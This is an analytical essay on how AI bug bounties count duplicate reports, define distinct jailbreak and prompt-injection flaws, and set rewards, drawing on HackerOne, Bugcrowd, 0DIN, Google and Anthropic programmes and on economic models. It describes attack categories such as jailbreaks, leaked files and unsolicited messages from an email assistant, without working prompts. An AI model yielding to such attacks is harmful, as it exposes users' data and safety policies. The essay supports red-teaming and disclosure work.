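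Automated checks could work especially well for jailbreaks. Sophos suggests starting a clean copy of a product and replaying the researcher's demonstration before an engineer reads the report. An AI company could run a submitted prompt 100 times and count how often it worked. This would also help with the unpredictable behaviour that made reports hard for Google to reproduce. Staff would then read only the promising reports, so the company would have less reason to limit how many each person can send. Staff would still need to check the model's answers before paying a large reward, because researchers can exploit automated graders' mistakes.

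Other measures used for software would work badly for AI models. An outside researcher usually cannot provide a fix that the company accepts for a commercial model, because she lacks access to its weights and training process. A company also cannot discuss a working biological jailbreak in public, hoping strangers will help fix it, as curl does with minor software flaws.

A record in software security is also a poor guide to who will find the most important AI flaws. A biologist may be much better than a web security specialist at recognising when a model has given useful instructions for a weapon, but may have no HackerOne score. Under GitHub's rule, she would start with four reports, while the specialist could file without limit. An AI company would do better to judge her qualifications directly, or to base its limits on her earlier reports about models.

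## What counts as a distinct AI vulnerability

A bounty that pays once for each flaw needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw, even if it limits how many reports a researcher can send. If the rule defines a flaw narrowly, two researchers who found nearly the same thing both earn the reward, but if it defines a flaw broadly, only one of them does. Researchers therefore need to know what a company counts as one flaw, as well as what it pays.

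### Counting repairs in ordinary software

Software companies usually count distinct vulnerabilities by the number of repairs needed. Bugcrowd sums up its approach as "touch the code or make a change, pay the bug". In one of its examples, a researcher reports 15 pages on which an attacker could run a script in a visitor's browser. The pages share three faulty inputs, so engineers probably need to make three changes, and Bugcrowd would usually recommend three rewards. In another example, a researcher finds ten places where an attacker could send commands to a database. All ten flaws are the same type, but Bugcrowd warns companies not to pay for just one, because repairing it would probably leave the other nine open.

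Under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, four reports about the same page can also earn four rewards if each needs its own code change. When many reports come from one widespread weakness, HackerOne recommends paying the first three in full and adding a single discretionary bonus for the rest. If fifty pages all lacked the same protection, a company would pay one reward under Bugcrowd's guidance and at least three under HackerOne's. Companies can opt out of HackerOne's standards.

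The CVE Program, which gives publicly known software flaws unique numbers, has used a similar test. Under its older *CVE Counting Rules*, the person assigning the numbers first checks whether engineers could fix each problem independently.

### Why the repair test fits models badly

Anderson's question for Intigriti's clients was whether the fix for the first report would also have resolved the second. The answer is usually yes or no for a website, but it may be a percentage for a model. Suppose two prompts each produce a forbidden answer 60% of the time. After the company retrains the model, the first works 2% of the time and the second 20%. The fix helped with both, but whether it resolved the second depends on how low a success rate the company decides to count as resolved.

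A company could publish a threshold, such as calling the second prompt a duplicate if it succeeds fewer than five times in 100 runs after the repair. A prompt with a true success rate of 10% would fall below that threshold in only about one test in 40. But the second researcher would have to wait for the repair to learn whether she had earned anything.

The result can also depend on which product staff test. Google found reports harder to validate when products gave their models different starting instructions, or when an attack took several messages. Two analysts could try the same prompt in different products and disagree about whether there was a flaw.

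Model updates can also make a flaw disappear and later return. If a jailbreak reported in March stops working in April and a different person reports it in June, the company could reasonably call the June report either a duplicate or a new flaw in a new model. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies, recommends freezing non-critical updates while a bounty runs. That is practical for a two-week campaign but much less so for a permanent programme.

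Companies also often block jailbreaks with a filter and leave the model unchanged. Bugcrowd does not accept a filter as the repair for a website, because the faulty code is still there and somebody will eventually get past the filter. Somebody will eventually get past a model's filter too, but the model may have no underlying defect that engineers know how to remove. A company that strictly followed Bugcrowd's rule might therefore have no repairs to count. If it did count filters, dozens of unrelated jailbreaks could be counted as one flaw because a single retrained filter blocks them all.

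### Eight reports, five ways to count them

A company could count exact prompts, techniques, harmful outcomes or affected products instead of repairs, and the choice can change its total bounty bill severalfold.

Suppose a company offers $5,000 for each distinct flaw in its chatbot and its email assistant. Eight researchers send one report each, in the order below. The numbers stand for different prompts and the letters for different techniques.

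| Report | Prompt | Technique | Harmful outcome | Product | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Forbidden advice | Chatbot | First filter update |
| 2 | 1 | A | Forbidden advice | Chatbot | First filter update |
| 3 | 2 | A | Forbidden advice | Chatbot | First filter update |
| 4 | 3 | B | Forbidden advice | Chatbot | Second filter update |
| 5 | 4 | A | Leaked file | Email assistant | Check on file access |
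| 6 | 5 | C | Leaked file | Email assistant | Check on file access |
| 7 | 6 | C | Unwanted message | Email assistant | Approval before sending |
| 8 | 7 | D | Unwanted message | Email assistant | Approval before sending |

If the company pays only the first report of each flaw, its bill depends on the unit as follows:

| Unit | Distinct flaws | Bill | Reports that earn $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
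| Exact prompt | 7 | $35,000 | All except 2 |
| Technique | 4 | $20,000 | 1, 4, 6, 8 |
| Harmful outcome | 3 | $15,000 | 1, 5, 7 |
| Product | 2 | $10,000 | 1, 5 |
| Repair | 4 | $20,000 | 1, 4, 5, 7 |

The company would pay the same total whether it counted techniques or repairs, but to different people. Researcher 5 earns $5,000 if the company counts repairs but nothing if it counts techniques, because researcher 1 had already used technique A on the chatbot. The reverse is true for researcher 6.

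Counting each exact prompt as a distinct vulnerability is the easiest rule to automate and to exploit, since a researcher can change a few words and submit the prompt again. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks from one Gray Swan entrant, which could have cost $315,000 at $5,000 each.

Counting techniques prevents this, but somebody has to decide where one technique ends and the next begins. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, runs a programme called 0DIN that pays for flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's published taxonomy sorts jailbreaks into categories, strategies and techniques, and it names most of its public disclosures after a tactic. Of the 31 disclosures in one of its indexes, 29 cover several models. Some of the tactics have such similar names that another reviewer might have merged them. The index doesn't show whether 0DIN groups its payments the same way.

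HackerOne comes closest to counting vulnerabilities by outcome. For safety problems, it advises companies to set "flags", which are specified bad results with a fixed price for each level of severity. In one example, a company might pay $250 for a prompt that makes a model generate an image containing blood. HackerOne recommends flags because researchers may find several ways to trigger the same problem, but it doesn't say whether a second researcher who reaches the same flag by a different method should also earn the $250.

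Google's and 0DIN's price lists both sort flaws partly by their consequences, which determines how much a report pays but not how many flaws there are.

Counting vulnerabilities by model suits a company that wants to test each release separately. In its 2025 biology rounds, OpenAI offered a new first prize for each model. This becomes expensive when closely related models share a weakness. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists 12 OpenAI models, and 0DIN's starting reward for a jailbreak is at most $1,000. If 0DIN paid separately for each model, one technique that worked on all 12 could earn $12,000. 0DIN limits this risk by accepting only flaws that affect the latest generation of models.

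HackerOne recommends a full reward for a known flaw if a researcher finds it in a separate product line and the finding changes the company's understanding of how widespread the problem is. Under that rule, report 5 would have a good claim to a reward even if the company otherwise counted vulnerabilities by technique.

Companies can also combine units. If the company counted each pairing of technique and outcome, the eight reports would contain six flaws and cost $30,000. Gray Swan's agent competition counted each pairing of scenario and model, so an old technique could score again on a new target.

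### One repair or several

The repair row in the example is less certain than it looks, because the company chooses the repairs. If its engineers put one new filter in front of both products and it blocked all seven prompts, the company could claim that the eight reports describe a single flaw and pay $5,000. If it instead treated them as one widespread weakness under HackerOne's standards, it would normally pay the first three different reports in full, a total of $15,000, and consider a bonus for the others.

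The company's bill would rise to $25,000 if prompt 2 still worked 20% of the time after the first filter update, because report 3 would then require a separate repair.

Whether a flaw counts as new can also depend on timing, because HackerOne treats a way around a completed fix as a separate flaw with its own reward. In one of its examples, a company blocks an attack on its website with a filter, a researcher finds a different input that gets through, and the company pays her the same amount again. Under this rule, prompt 2 would be a duplicate if reported before the chatbot's filter was updated, but could earn $5,000 if reported after.

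If a company has to pay again whenever a fix fails, it has good reason to fix the vulnerability properly, but researchers also have a reason to hold back a second prompt until the first fix is finished, to get paid again. HackerOne forbids researchers to stockpile such workarounds and suggests that companies consider a bonus for those who include them in the first report. It would be hard to prove that a researcher had delayed reporting a prompt, so the bonus will probably reduce stockpiling more than the ban.

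### Partial payment for duplicates

Under a strict first-reporter rule, a mistake about whether a report is a duplicate costs a researcher the whole reward. Mozilla's programmes reduce that loss. Under 0DIN's terms, updated on 2 October 2026, researchers who report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days of the first report split the bounty. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, which covers its ordinary software, has a similar rule but allows 48 hours.

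For low-severity flaws, 0DIN pays the first researcher in full, the second 50% and the third 20%. Later researchers receive only credit. 0DIN therefore pays at most $850 for a $500 flaw ($500, $250 and $100), however many people report it. If 0DIN mistakes a new $500 flaw for the second report of an old one, the researcher loses $250, rather than the full $500 they would lose if duplicates earned nothing.

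Reward sharing can also be abused. If two researchers independently find a medium-severity flaw worth $2,500, an equal split gives each of them $1,250. But if one of them gets two friends to file it as well, that group receives $1,875 and the other researcher gets $625. 0DIN checks government identification before it pays anyone, which should stop a person from using several false names but not from recruiting friends.

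0DIN also lets researchers send a short summary before the full report. Within three business days, it tells them whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much it might pay. They can then decide whether to reveal the details, but the terms do not promise that this first answer will rule out a duplicate.

### Are jailbreaks too hard to deduplicate?

Google said it excluded jailbreaks from its bounty partly because duplicates are hard to recognise. Other companies do pay for jailbreaks and have found ways to decide which ones are new. Anthropic pays for "novel" universal jailbreaks, 0DIN requires the flaws it pays for to be original, and OpenAI's Kaggle judges scored entries on novelty.

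Showing that the decisions are consistent is harder. Anthropic does not define "novel" and makes awards at its own discretion. 0DIN has published exactly how it divides the payment for a duplicate, but its terms contain no test for whether two jailbreaks are the same, and its awards are also discretionary. Neither has published how often two reviewers working separately agree on whether a jailbreak is new, which would be the most useful evidence of consistency.

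Google's objection was that it was hard to write rules for duplicates that were compatible with paying the first reporter. Anthropic and 0DIN have not disproved this, because they rely on judgement where Google wanted a rule. They do show that a company can pay for jailbreaks without such a rule if researchers will accept less certainty about their rewards.

Duplicates also become harder to find as reports accumulate, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of reports. Participants in Anthropic's first invited test submitted 113 reports, which makes 6,328 possible pairs, and ten times as many reports would make about 638,000. Software could narrow the search. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* reports that the company's AI tool suggested at least one possible duplicate for 92% of the reports it processed, and that 80% to 95% of its suggestions were accurate.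 People still made the final decisions. These are HackerOne's figures for its own product, and they do not show how well the tool would work on jailbreaks.

Many companies have avoided the problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Vendors most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorisation and model extraction, and most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Access and authorisation flaws are also the most likely to have an ordinary code fix that staff can count.

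### Standard reports for AI flaws

Staff can compare two reports more easily if both contain the same kinds of information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they collected very different details. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Most asked only for the model's name or left other details to a free-text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also needed the model's version and the location of the person reporting the problem, as well as how that person had accessed the model.

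Whether two reports match can depend on the exact system each researcher tested. "Claude" could mean any of several models, with or without extended reasoning, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. If two researchers each write only "Claude" on their forms, an analyst may treat two flaws as one or count one flaw twice.

Longpre and colleagues built an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. People who answer yes to the third get guidance on where to report the material instead of continuing with the form.

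The form records the type of flaw, the harm and the affected system separately. A company could therefore count the same reports by outcome or by product, and compare what it would pay under each rule before choosing one. Longpre and colleagues did not propose a unit for bounties. They accept every kind of flaw, and their definition, which draws partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and other co-authors, covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This includes almost any problem, but one "behaviour" could be a single answer or a model's general tendency to give such answers.

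FLARE-AI also lets a researcher send one report to many developers. This helps when a technique works on several companies' models, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If five companies receive the same report and each pays for new flaws in its own products, the researcher could earn five rewards for one discovery. That seems fair if each company has to make its own repair. But reporting to the companies first could cost her a reward from 0DIN, which pays its reduced rewards for low-severity duplicates only if nobody has already told the vendor about the flaw.

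Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. When they published the paper, the team had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports or faster triage. Its effect on disputes over duplicates is also unknown.

### Public identifiers and OpenAI's policy

A shared identifier could let researchers and companies refer to the same flaw without repeating its details. CVE numbers do this for ordinary software. The CVE Program (2016) explained in a draft that counting flaws correctly makes it less likely that one flaw will receive two numbers, and helps separate problems that were confused in a single report.

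OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Its policy of 20 November 2025 generally reserves them for important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software that it distributes. OpenAI generally does not assign them to flaws on its own servers, and it excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies (OpenAI, 2025).

Under OpenAI's policy, probably none of the eight invented reports would receive a number. The first four are jailbreaks. The other four involve leaks and unwanted messages, which are closer to ordinary security flaws, but they would generally be excluded too if the email assistant runs on the company's servers. A similar flaw in a program that users install could qualify.

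It makes sense to treat installed software differently from hosted services, because users can identify the update they need by its CVE number, while a company can change its own servers without customers having to do anything. But a CVE number would also give researchers a public record that a flaw existed and when somebody reported it. Without that record, a researcher usually has no public entry to compare with a jailbreak that a company rejects as a duplicate.

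Extending CVE numbers to jailbreaks wouldn't settle which ones count as distinct. The separate authorities that assign the numbers sometimes make counting mistakes even with ordinary software, and the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* lists three common causes: too little research into how pieces of code are related, two authorities numbering the same flaw without talking to each other, and typing errors. An identifier for model flaws would need to include at least the model version, the date and a success rate, or nobody could tell later whether an old flaw had returned.

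### Who gains from splitting or merging reports

Researchers usually earn more if a company counts one discovery as several vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a technique that works on ten forbidden questions could write ten reports, each with a different question and a slightly different prompt. If the company paid $5,000 for each distinct prompt, she would receive $50,000 for one technique.

A company usually saves money by counting several reports as one vulnerability. It could attribute almost any prompt injection to the same root cause, that the model follows instructions it should ignore. That may be accurate, but it is too broad to be useful for counting vulnerabilities. After paying for the first report, the company could reject every later prompt injection as a duplicate, even if it leaked different data and needed a different repair.

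Researchers sometimes benefit when a company counts several flaws as one. Under the lower of HackerOne's two suggested price lists for AI flaws, four medium-severity reports earn $3,000 in total and one critical report earns $5,000, so a researcher who can combine four medium flaws into one critical attack earns $2,000 more if the company treats them as a single report. HackerOne advises companies to pay for the overall impact of such a combination, and to consider a bonus when flaws reported separately turn out to work together. Universal jailbreak prizes create a similar incentive, because ten prompts that each work on one question may earn far less than one prompt that works on all ten.

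A company can reduce these arguments by publishing its unit with a few worked examples, as Bugcrowd has done for websites. It should also apply the unit consistently. If it counts all prompt injections as one flaw when deciding whom to pay, it should not count each one separately when it announces how many flaws it has fixed.

### Appeals

A researcher who thinks Google has wrongly merged her report with another can challenge the decision informally by adding an explanation to the closed report. Google says its staff will consider it and reply.

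HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* describes a more formal way to resolve disputes, including those over duplicates. A researcher must have a positive signal score and apply within three months of the report's closure. HackerOne then asks the company to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne staff review the evidence and may press the company to reconsider, but HackerOne does not claim any power to overrule it. HackerOne may also choose to pay the researcher from its own Make It Right Fund.

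A researcher who disputes a duplicate ruling may have to do so without seeing the report that supposedly matches hers, which makes it hard to prove that the root causes differ. HackerOne's mediators no longer add outside researchers to original reports, citing security and privacy. Cantina never shows researchers the original, but Rao writes in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* that they can ask for a review if they have new proof, such as a different root cause or attack path.

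Platforms also have their own interests. Katie Moussouris, a security consultant and former HackerOne executive, told TechTarget that the word "mediation" was "kind of misleading", because a platform was unlikely to stand up to its own customers. That reluctance would favour merging reports. She also objected to the 20% commission HackerOne charged on each bounty. The commission gave HackerOne an interest in higher payments and so, if anything, in splitting reports. HackerOne told TechTarget that it had since changed its fees.

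A better appeals process for model flaws would give the two disputed reports to a reviewer who works for neither the company nor the platform. The reviewer could test both prompts on the model before and after the repair, apply the company's published definition of a distinct vulnerability, and explain the decision without revealing the other researcher's prompt. The company would have to keep a copy of the old model and its filters until the appeal deadline, because an update could otherwise remove both flaws before the reviewer compared them.

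## Whether paying once spreads the search

Once a company decides which reports describe the same flaw, it can choose how many to pay for. One argument for paying for only the first is that it spreads researchers across different flaws. If ten people are already looking for the most valuable flaw, an eleventh may do better to look for something else. A small model shows when this works.

### Twelve researchers and two flaws

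Suppose a product has two flaws, one worth $10,000 and one worth $2,000. Twelve equally skilled researchers each choose one flaw to look for. They all find the flaw they chose, and their reports arrive in random order. Searching costs nothing. The researchers know both prices and roughly how many others are looking for each flaw, and they care only about their expected reward.

If the company pays only for the first report of each flaw, ten researchers look for the larger flaw and two for the smaller one. Each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of $10,000 and each of the two has a one-in-two chance of $2,000, so everybody expects $1,000. Nobody gains by switching, because a researcher who left the larger flaw would expect $667 and one who left the smaller flaw would expect $909.

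If the company pays for every report, anyone who finds the larger flaw can earn $10,000, however many others report it, so all twelve look for that flaw and nobody finds the smaller one.

Paying for the first three reports has the same effect on the search. If all twelve researchers look for the larger flaw, each has a three-in-twelve chance of earning $10,000, or $2,500 on average. A researcher who switched to the other flaw would earn a certain $2,000, so nobody switches.

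| Reports paid per flaw | Looking for the $10,000 flaw | Looking for the $2,000 flaw | Expected reward each | Company's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 10 | 2 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| First two | 10 | 2 | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| First three | 12 | 0 | $2,500 | $30,000 |
| Every report | 12 | 0 | $10,000 | $120,000 |

Paying for two reports of each flaw instead of one doubles the bill but leaves the search unchanged, because it doubles the money available for both flaws. Paying for a third report changes the incentives, because only two people were looking for the smaller flaw and all the extra money goes to the larger one.

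The result depends on the prices as well as the payment rule. If the smaller flaw were worth $4,000, nine researchers would look for the larger flaw and three for the smaller one, whether the company paid for one report or three. A company can reward a few duplicates without concentrating the search if its prices are close enough together.

Splitting one reward among everyone who reports the same bug also keeps researchers spread out. Ten people who share $10,000 get $1,000 each, which is what each would expect on average if only the first were paid. In the model, an equal split removes the luck of being first without changing where anyone searches. Mozilla's *Firefox's Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) announced that Mozilla was replacing its first-reporter rule for Firefox with a split among everyone who reported a bug within 72 hours of the first report, with larger shares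 for better reports.

0DIN's scale for low-severity duplicates, which pays 100%, 50% and then 20%, would have a small effect on the search. If the company in the model used this scale for both flaws, eleven researchers would look for the larger one and one for the smaller.

Even the split of ten and two wastes a lot of work, because one researcher on each flaw would have been enough. Paying once mostly shifts the cost of the duplicated work from the company to the researchers.

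### When searching is costly or often fails

Suppose each search takes $1,500 worth of a researcher's time, and researchers can choose not to take part. If the company pays only for the first report of each flaw, six look for the larger flaw, one looks for the smaller flaw and five don't take part. A seventh person looking for the larger flaw would expect to earn $1,429, less than the $1,500 their time is worth. The company still learns of both flaws, and the researchers waste less time.

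If the company pays for the first three reports, all twelve researchers still look for the larger flaw. Each expects $1,000 after costs, compared with $500 for a researcher who switched to the smaller one. If a search cost $2,500, nobody would look for the smaller flaw under any of these rules, and the company would have to pay more for it.

Uncertain success changes the result more. Suppose searching is free again, but each researcher has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw she looks for, independently of the others. If all twelve look for the larger flaw and only the first report earns money, each expects

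$10,000 × (1 − 0.9¹²) ÷ 12 ≈ $598

The only researcher looking for the smaller flaw would expect to earn just $200, so all twelve look for the larger one, even though the company pays for it only once. Competition deters researchers less when most of them will fail. At these prices, paying once starts to spread the search only when each researcher's chance of success exceeds about 42%.

This concentration can be useful. If each researcher has a 10% chance of success, the twelve together have a 72% chance of finding the larger flaw. The twelfth adds about three percentage points, worth $314 if the reward reflects the harm the flaw could do. She would add only $200 by looking for the smaller flaw instead.

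At a 30% success rate, the twelfth researcher adds only about $59 of value by looking for the larger flaw and would add $600 by looking for the smaller one. She still looks for the larger flaw because she expects to earn $822 from it. Most of that comes from the chance of reporting the flaw before somebody else who would have found it anyway.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical study of bounties, found that policies to reduce duplicate reports can leave a company worse off.

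### After a quota fills or somebody wins the prize

A category quota can push researchers towards the less serious flaw. Suppose the $10,000 flaw is a data leak, and the company has already paid for its yearly maximum of ten leaks. An eleventh leak earns nothing, so all twelve researchers look for the $2,000 flaw and expect $167 each.

Until the quota fills, researchers who find different leaks compete for the remaining payments, so they have a reason to report a flaw before they understand it. Once the quota is full, they have a reason to keep new leaks to themselves until the next year.

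Paying nothing for additional leaks may be sensible if a company already knows of more leaks than its engineers can repair. If a company still wants to hear about serious leaks, paying less for additional ones would be safer than paying nothing.

A one-time prize has a similar effect. If the $10,000 is a prize for the first universal jailbreak, the model gives the same split of ten and two until somebody wins. After that, everyone has a reason to look for the $2,000 flaw or move to another company, even if other universal jailbreaks would be easy to find. If the company keeps the win secret, some researchers may keep searching for a prize that no longer exists. The company would get free testing for a while, but researchers who found out would have good reason to avoid its next competition.

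The model also assumes that everyone who looks for the larger flaw finds the same one. Twelve people looking for a universal jailbreak might find twelve different ones. A company that pays for each new jailbreak, as Anthropic does, may then get useful information even when many people are looking for the same kind of flaw.

### Evidence from software bounties

The model's main prediction is about where researchers search, which is hard to observe. Companies see the reports researchers send, but usually not the weeks they spend searching without finding anything. The available studies instead measure how reports change when prices change and when rival programmes launch.

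*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties and Firefox paid about $570,000 for 190, so Chrome rewarded 2.6 times as many flaws for nearly the same money. Chrome's rewards averaged roughly $1,160 and were usually low but could be very high, while Firefox's were fixed at $3,000.

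This could mean that a small chance of a large reward attracts more researchers than a fixed payment. Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* reported that Finifter and colleagues considered Google's tiered rewards much more attractive. But the two browsers differ in other ways, and the researchers attributed Firefox's larger number of critical flaws to its architecture. The comparison is also weak evidence about paying once, because it concerns the size of rewards, not how many people can earn one for the same flaw.

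Most people who earned a reward from either browser's bounty program earned only one. Many of them may have found their flaw by chance and so never made the choice in the model.

#### Moving to new programmes

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They found that researchers had good reason to move on after a few discoveries. In a single programme, a researcher's total reward grew with each additional flaw, but her chance of getting that far fell faster. If *k* is the number of flaws she has found, the expected payoff changed roughly as

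*k*^1.40 × *k*^−1.85 = *k*^−0.45

By this formula, the expected payoff at the tenth flaw is about 35% of that at the first. Across all programmes, the same calculation gave *k*^0.19, so the expected payoff was about 55% higher at the tenth flaw than at the first. Researchers did better by trying several programmes than by searching one in depth.

Maillart and colleagues then tested whether new programmes drew reports away from existing ones. They compared each programme's monthly reports with the number of programmes launched that month, allowing for the company's popularity, its average bounty and the programme's age. In their simplest version, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to an existing programme.

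They found that older programmes lost the least, when they had expected the opposite. In the version that also allowed for lasting differences between programmes, the estimated loss shrank with age and would disappear after about 16 months. New programmes that paid more also seemed to draw away more reports, but the evidence was weak.

These results are consistent with researchers leaving crowded or well-searched targets when a better one appears, but they do not show that paying once makes them leave. Researchers may also leave because they have run out of ideas, which could happen even if every duplicate earned the full reward.

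The study also suggests that researchers are not interchangeable. The number of flaws found in a programme grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, so a programme with twice as many people would find about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues thought each newcomer brought a different mix of skills and habits. If they are right, ten people looking at the same feature may find several different flaws, and a company might gain more by recruiting new people than by redirecting those it has.

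#### Raising the price

Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a large private dataset from HackerOne, where Ng worked, to estimate how much raising rewards increases the number of valid reports. A simple comparison could be misleading, since a company might raise its rewards because it was receiving too few reports. They therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in rewards that have no other connection with the number of reports.

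They estimated a median price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, so a company that doubled its rewards could expect only 10% to 20% more reports. *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar's earlier thesis, gave the same range. The thesis also found, as Maillart and colleagues had, that new programmes reduced reports to existing ones, but the published article did not confirm this. The evidence that researchers switch between programmes is therefore less settled than the evidence that higher rewards only slightly increase the total number of reports.

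Researchers can respond weakly to higher rewards overall but strongly for particular flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum reward for flaws in Google's most sensitive systems (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier (Tier 3) stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, examined 957 distinct flaws that 487 researchers reported from January 2023 to December 2024.

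| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws per month | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Average reward | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| Tier 0 flaws per month | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Average reward for a Tier 0 flaw | $7,417 | $16,626 |

The elasticity for all flaws was 0.206, close to the estimate from HackerOne. For Tier 0 it was 7.24, which would mean that researchers responded very strongly to the higher reward. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 32.4, because the monthly averages amount to only about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after.

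Researchers also seem to have moved away from less valuable targets. The share of flaws in Tier 2 fell by 15 percentage points, or about half, and their number fell from roughly ten a month to seven. Tier 3 did not shrink in the same way, perhaps because many people who report minor flaws find them while doing something else. Wang and colleagues suggested that these "incidental" researchers hardly respond to higher rewards, while professionals do.

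Experienced participants found many of the additional high-value flaws. The number of newcomers did not rise noticeably, but a few were very productive. This suggests that raising rewards in one category can draw skilled people from other categories and perhaps from other companies, as the model predicts.

The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for Tier 0 flaws than for the total. Tests for a sudden change in the total number of flaws in July 2024 were inconclusive. When Wang and colleagues left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme that October, the total no longer rose, but the number of Tier 0 flaws still did.

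They also found that only a handful of researchers switched between Google's separate programmes, probably because the programmes cover different kinds of software. A company may therefore find it easier to redirect a web specialist from one web flaw to another than to turn her into an expert on Android phones.

None of these studies compared paying for the first report with paying for several. Wang and colleagues counted each flaw once, however many people reported it, so their figures cannot show how many people were searching for the same flaw. Mozilla's change in 2020 would be a better test because it directly changed how duplicates were treated. But Mozilla also raised some rewards at the same time, including a new minimum of $8,000 for attacks that escape the browser's protective "sandbox", so the two effects would be hard to separate.

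### Rewards that rise until somebody reports

All of these programmes had to set prices before they knew how hard a flaw would be to find. In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed letting the price rise until somebody accepts it. Ozment (2004) developed the idea using auction theory in *Bug Auctions*.

The reward starts at a minimum, *R₀*, and grows at a steady rate, *r*. If *t* is the time since the last reward, the current reward is

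*R* = *R₀* + *rt*

The first person to report a flaw receives the current reward, which then returns to the minimum. Later reports of the same flaw earn nothing. Less serious flaws earn a fixed fraction of the current reward.

In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour. (His text says $1 a day, but his calculations use an hourly rate.) A tester reports a minor defect after ten hours and receives a tenth of $110, or $11. Later, nobody reports anything for two weeks, and the reward rises to $436. A flaw that was not worth looking for at $100 may be worth looking for at $436, and the company did not have to know this in advance.

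The total cost is also fairly predictable. Growth adds *r* for each unit of time, and each report adds at most *R₀*. At $1 an hour, a year with 20 serious flaws would cost no more than

$8,760 + 20 × $100 = $10,760

If nobody has claimed a $1,000 reward, customers can also infer that finding a new flaw in the product probably costs more than that. This inference holds only if enough capable people are looking, so Ozment suggested starting with a high reward to persuade them to learn the product.

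#### The incentive to wait

A researcher who has found a flaw can earn more by keeping it to herself for a while, but somebody else may report it first. Suppose the reward grows by $24 a day, and each day there is a 2% chance that another person reports her flaw. Waiting pays as long as 2% of the current reward is less than $24, so she waits until the reward reaches about $1,200. If the reward starts at $100, that takes 46 days.

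A researcher who has found a flaw might report it sooner because a report of any other flaw would also reset the reward. But if nobody else is likely to find hers, she has little reason to hurry. Ozment acknowledged that rising rewards save money but slow reporting. The delay matters more after a product's release, when attackers could be using the same flaw.

Researchers could also agree to wait for a higher reward. Ozment suggested keeping the number of participants secret, so that no group could be sure it included everyone. A company could cheat by having an accomplice report a known flaw whenever the reward became too large. Ozment wanted an independent party to check the reports and hold the prize money.

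A single rising reward for all flaws does little to direct researchers towards neglected categories, because each report resets the reward for every category. A company could instead set a separate rising reward for each category. If nobody reported a data leak for three months, the reward for leaks would keep growing, while frequent reports would keep the rewards in other categories low. This would spread the search more directly than a first-reporter rule, although researchers might still hold back flaws in the neglected categories.

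Other proposals reward the researcher instead of the delay. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, discussed paying people more for each successive valid report, to stop them from leaving for other programmes, and giving talented researchers grants even if they find nothing. The consultancy thought these ideas came close to hiring a firm to review the code. The results from HackerOne suggest the ideas could also be expensive. Maillart and colleagues calculated that a company would have to raise its rewards steeply to keep a researcher searching the same programme, and that even this would fail if she had reached the limit of what she could find.

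They preferred to direct researchers to new code, for example by temporarily raising rewards after a major update. OpenAI's 30% bonus for flaws in recently launched features is similar.

### How far this applies to AI flaws

There seems to be no published study of how researchers looking for AI flaws respond to reward size, or of whether paying only once for each flaw makes them look for different ones. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024, partly to avoid the effects of new AI tools and new AI bounties. The number of reports remained high in 2025, but by then Google had added AI products to its programmes and other companies had raised their rewards.

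The software results probably apply best to AI flaws that resemble ordinary software flaws. For example, an assistant might show a user someone else's files. Web researchers already look for similar leaks, and the company usually pays once for each repair. A large increase in the reward for such leaks would probably draw experienced researchers away from less valuable flaws, as Google's increase seems to have done.

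They are a weaker guide to universal jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who takes part, so a higher reward cannot bring in people they haven't admitted. Most attempts also fail, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first invited test. When the odds of success are that low, the model predicts that a valuable prize attracts almost everyone, whether or not the company pays later finders. To spread the search, a company would have to narrow the gap between its rewards or assign people to different targets.

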